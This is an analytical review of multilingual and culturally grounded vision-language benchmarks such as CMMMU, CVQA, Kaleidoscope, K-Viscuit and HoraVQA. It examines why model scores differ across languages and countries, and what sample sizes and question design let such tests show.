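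GPT-4V scored 12 points lower on CMMMU than on MMMU. Zhang, Du and colleagues conclude that even the best models generalise poorly from one language to another. Differences in question format explain little of the gap. A quarter of CMMMU's questions are fill-in-the-blank, and GPT-4V got 27.4% of those right, but with MMMU's mix of formats it would still have scored only about 45% on CMMMU.

The scores by discipline, in percent, are harder to reconcile with a general language problem.

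| Discipline | GPT-4V on MMMU | GPT-4V on CMMMU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science | 76.3 | 44.2 | −32.1 |
| Business | 64.3 | 36.3 | −28.0 |
| Health and medicine | 63.5 | 46.8 | −16.7 |
| Science | 48.4 | 40.9 | −7.5 |
| Art and design | 65.3 | 61.0 | −4.3 |
| Technology and engineering | 41.7 | 41.5 | −0.2 |

If GPT-4V had trouble reading Chinese, its engineering score should have dropped too, unless the Chinese engineering questions were easier. The format probably matters most in business, since random guessing scores only 9.1% there. Guessing scores 23.8% in the humanities, so the drop there needs another explanation. The Chinese questions may depend more on Chinese history and institutions. The annotators may also have removed questions that a model can answer without the picture, which were common in MMMU's literature section.

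Refusals also account for part of the gap. They made up 12% of the errors the team sampled on CMMMU, compared with 3% on MMMU, and some came from questions about religion or real people. If these shares hold for all of GPT-4V's errors, refusals account for about 7 points of accuracy on CMMMU and 1 point on MMMU. The estimate is rough because the team sampled evenly across subjects, and GPT-4V might have got some of the questions it refused wrong anyway.

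CMMMU has no human score because testing people was too difficult to organise, according to Zhang, Du and colleagues. It's therefore unclear whether Chinese students would also find its questions harder than American students find MMMU's.

### The same 300 questions in seven languages

Translating one set of questions should remove this uncertainty, because the subject and difficulty stay the same. On xMMMU, GPT-4o scored 69.1% in English and averaged 58.3% in the other languages, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 65.8% and 57.7%. GPT-4o had made the translations, but this gave it no visible advantage.

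However, the English scores may come from a different set of questions. GPT-4o's English score of 69.1% isn't possible on 300 questions, because 207 correct answers give 69.0% and 208 give 69.3%. It matches the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4o on all 900 validation questions. If the English column covers all 900, the 300 translated questions could by chance be up to about 4 points easier or harder than the full set. That wouldn't explain a 10.8-point gap, but it makes the gap's size uncertain.

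Machine translation can also make a question harder by using the wrong technical term. This may be one reason GPT-4o lost so much less on JMMMU, where students had corrected its draft translations.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, propose a reason models do worse outside English, based on the inner workings of LLaVA-1.5. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. In the first five or so, the representation of a question in another language moves close to that of its English equivalent. The image's representation starts to match the names of the objects in it only after about layer 20. The model therefore interprets the foreign words before the picture can help. Replacing the picture with random noise hardly changed the early processing of the text.

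They then trained the early layers to represent images more meaningfully. This raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's average on xMMMU from 32.2% to 35.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. The 2.2-point advantage is small for a test with 300 questions, and all three scores are low. The explanation is plausible for this old model, but the gain is weak evidence for it.

### Recognising a monument and solving an exam question

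Translated questions can't show whether a model knows about other countries. Fluent speakers of each language wrote CVQA's questions, and about 89% of them had lived in the country they wrote about for more than 16 years. Romero and colleagues encouraged them to use their own photographs, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

One example from the paper is "In which city is this monument located?", with the options Jakarta, Bandung, Bali and Surabaya. Suppose the photograph shows a tall white column topped with a golden flame. Anyone who recognises Indonesia's National Monument knows the answer is Jakarta without further reasoning. A solver who doesn't recognise it has to guess, although Bali is easy to rule out because it is an island, not a city.

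Kaleidoscope's exams include biology, where a typical question might look like this invented one. A family tree shows two healthy parents and a daughter with an inherited disease caused by a single gene. How likely is their next child to have the disease: 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4?

Since both parents are healthy, the disease must be recessive, meaning that a person needs two faulty copies of the gene to become ill. If the gene were on the X chromosome, the daughter would have received one faulty copy from her father. He has only one X chromosome, so he would be ill himself. The gene must therefore be on another chromosome, and each parent has one faulty copy and one normal copy. The chance that a child inherits both faulty copies is

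1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

A model that learned genetics from English textbooks can solve a genetics problem in any language it reads well, but it can't deduce the name of a monument it has never encountered.

Listing the answer options helps a lot with recognition questions. Romero and colleagues also asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the CVQA questions without listing the options, then checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a model can give a long answer a low probability just because it is long.

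On Kaleidoscope's questions with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.9%, and 33.4% when Salazar and colleagues removed the images. About 70% of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the text. This is only one small model, and it scored not far above chance in both cases, so a stronger model may well use the images more.

### What a few hundred questions per country can show

A benchmark that covers many countries usually has few questions for each. The table shows five of Kaleidoscope's 18 languages. The last column is the margin of error, in percentage points, for a model that scores 50%.

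| Language | Subjects | Questions with images | Text-only questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 11 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Lithuanian | 6 | 340 | 340 | 3.8 |
| Arabic | 10 | 191 | 191 | 5.0 |
| Telugu | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Nepali | 1 | 126 | 0 | 8.7 |

If a model scores 50% in Portuguese and 42% in Nepali, the gap could be noise, because its margin of error is about 9 points. Kaleidoscope's overall score also weights every language equally, so one Nepali question counts as much as 16 Portuguese ones.

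Collecting more Nepali questions would reduce the noise but wouldn't make the comparison with Portuguese fair. All the Nepali questions have images, but only half the Portuguese ones do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55.6% on questions with images and 73.5% on text-only ones. At those rates, it would score about 9 points higher in Portuguese even if it were equally good in both languages.

The choice of subjects can matter even more. On questions with images, Claude scored 93.4% in sociology and 44.4% in mathematics. Models did best in Lithuanian, even though it has far fewer resources for training models than English or Spanish. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the Lithuanian questions come from graduation exams with a lot of humanities and social science. They acknowledge that they didn't control for difficulty or school level, so a ranking of languages by score is weak evidence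 of how well a model knows each language.

CVQA has at least 200 questions for each of its 39 country-language pairs. If every pair had exactly 200 and a model's true accuracy was 75% on all of them, chance alone would typically put its best and worst scores about 13 percentage points apart. The real spread from chance may be larger, because there are about two questions per photograph and a model that doesn't recognise the photograph is likely to miss both.

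Difficulty varies in CVQA too. Romero and colleagues note that some groups mostly wrote simple questions about what something is, while others asked for deeper knowledge. They warn that comparisons between countries may therefore be unfair. CVQA also has no set of questions in English about an English-speaking culture, so readers cannot tell whether 75% is lower than the same model would score on, say, American photographs.

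Comparing languages within one country avoids most of these problems, because every CVQA question appears in both English and the local language. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.7% on the Brazilian questions in English and 51.2% in Portuguese, and 40% on the Mongolian questions in English and 27.6% in Mongolian. These drops of about 10 and 12 points are good evidence that the model processes both languages less well than English, and the Mongolian drop might have been larger if the score hadn't been close to chance. The 21-point gap between the two countries in English is much harder to interpret, because the model may have less knowledge of Mongolia or the Mongolian team may have written harder questions.

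### Letting a model draft the questions

Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation*, used a model to draft questions because writing hundreds by hand for every country is slow and people tend to repeat their own ideas. Their Korean test, K-Viscuit, has 657 questions about 237 images. Native speakers chose the images and wrote a few sample questions for each category. GPT-4-Turbo received these samples, guidelines, the image and a description of it, and drafted more questions with four options each. Native speakers then selected, corrected or rejected the drafts.

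One picture shows yutnori, a Korean board game in which players throw four sticks. The reviewers accepted a question about which throw lets a player move backwards, but rejected one about the season when people play it. They rejected many factually correct drafts because the questions missed the cultural point, or only tested recognition when they were meant to require cultural knowledge.

K-Viscuit has 237 questions that require identifying something and 420 that require knowledge about it. A simple question is whether a sweet is yugwa, yakbap, maejap-gwa or yakgwa. A harder one, about a child's first birthday, is what people traditionally predict for his future. By Korean custom, the child picks an object from a table, and the object is supposed to show what he will become. The solver has to know this custom and see what the child has picked.

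Other questions can be answered with little help from the picture. One is about how Koreans traditionally hold a glass when someone pours them a drink. The answer, with two hands, is the same whatever the photograph shows.

GPT-4o scored 89.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 81.6% and GPT-4-Turbo 80.8%. Drafting the questions gave GPT-4-Turbo no obvious advantage, although GPT-4o comes from the same company and may have benefited. GPT-4-Turbo got almost a fifth of the questions wrong, but it had a description of each image only while drafting, and people had changed some of the drafts before the test.

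All the questions are in English because the authors wanted to test cultural knowledge separately from language, though they concede that the two can't be fully separated. One question shows a millstone and asks for the meaning of a Korean proverb about a missing wooden handle. The proverb refers to a ridiculous situation, and a model can hardly work this out without having learned the Korean expression.

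In *ChinaHeritaQA*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated more of the work. They collected 2,279 photographs of 51 Chinese World Heritage sites from the social network Weibo. GPT-4o turned encyclopedia and UNESCO texts about each site into a list of facts, such as its name, period and function. From these facts the team made 14,133 questions in Chinese and English, which annotators checked. The wrong options include a site of the same type, one in the same province and one outside China.

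The number of questions overstates how much ChinaHeritaQA tests, because the answers depend on the site and not on the individual photograph. The questions cover at most 51 × 7 = 357 combinations of site and question type. A model that misdates a site will probably get the dating question wrong for every photograph of it.

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.5%, compared with 67.3% for three native speakers with a college education. It identified the site in 95.1% of cases but the dynasty in only 64.4%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognition but weak at cultural and historical reasoning. But people also did worse at dating sites (44.7%) than at identifying them (76.0%), and the model led by 19 to 20 points on both tasks, which suggests that dating a building from a photograph is hard for everyone. The three people agreed on only 16% of the dating questions, which the researchers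 take as a sign that many are ambiguous. None of the three was a heritage expert, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would do against a specialist.

### Culture, nationality and facts about objects

Tests organised by country can give the impression that everyone in a country shares one culture. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that common knowledge can differ between cities and between age groups, and that CVQA doesn't capture this. CVQA partly addresses the problem by grouping questions by both country and language. Indonesia has separate sets in Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau, France has one in Breton, and Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain wrote different questions. Even so, a Javanese question written by a few people, often in their twenties, may reflect only what students in one city know.

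Another objection is that these tests reduce culture to facts about objects. Romero and colleagues say they use local common knowledge, such as dishes, places and history, only as a proxy for culture, and that it does not capture every nuance. They leave a broader definition to later work. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it means that a high score is only limited evidence that a model understands a culture.

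The multiple-choice format encourages questions about objects, because each question needs one answer that everyone accepts. People agree more easily on the name of a dish than on what makes a guest polite. Using a heritage list narrows the coverage further. Zhang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that UNESCO's framework may leave out local or disputed accounts of a site's history. Their photographs also favour places that visitors like to photograph, and two regions, Shanxi and Chongqing, supply almost a quarter of the questions.

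Masala, Leordeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Înțelegi românește?*, criticise some multilingual tests for pairing Romanian questions with the same images used for every other language, so the pictures have nothing to do with Romania. The team built its own test, HoraVQA, with 580 questions that seven volunteers wrote in Romanian. They say they know of no earlier benchmark that tests knowledge of Romania's visual culture, but this overlooks CVQA, whose 302 Romanian questions they use elsewhere in the same paper.

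HoraVQA's most useful feature is a label on each question that records whether answering it requires knowledge of Romania. Every picture shows something Romanian, but only 329 of the 580 questions require such knowledge. Counting the people in a photograph of a folk dance, for instance, requires no knowledge of the dance. The share of questions that require knowledge of Romania is lowest for daily life (46%) and highest for recent history (68%).

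CVQA has no such label. Its reviewers tried to remove questions that weren't cultural, but some may have remained. In English, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 58.9% on questions about people and everyday life and 45.4% on questions about food. Romero and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains many pictures of everyday activities. Another possible reason, based on the Romanian labels, is that fewer of the everyday questions require local knowledge.

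About a third of HoraVQA's questions have no answer options, so they can ask what something means. One shows the painting *Revolutionary Romania* and asks for its significance. According to the reference answer, the painting is an allegory of freedom, unity and national rebirth, and the woman in it stands for the hopes of the revolutionaries of 1848. Answering such a question takes more than naming the painting, but a second model has to judge whether a reply is good enough, and it may have less knowledge of Romania than the question writers.
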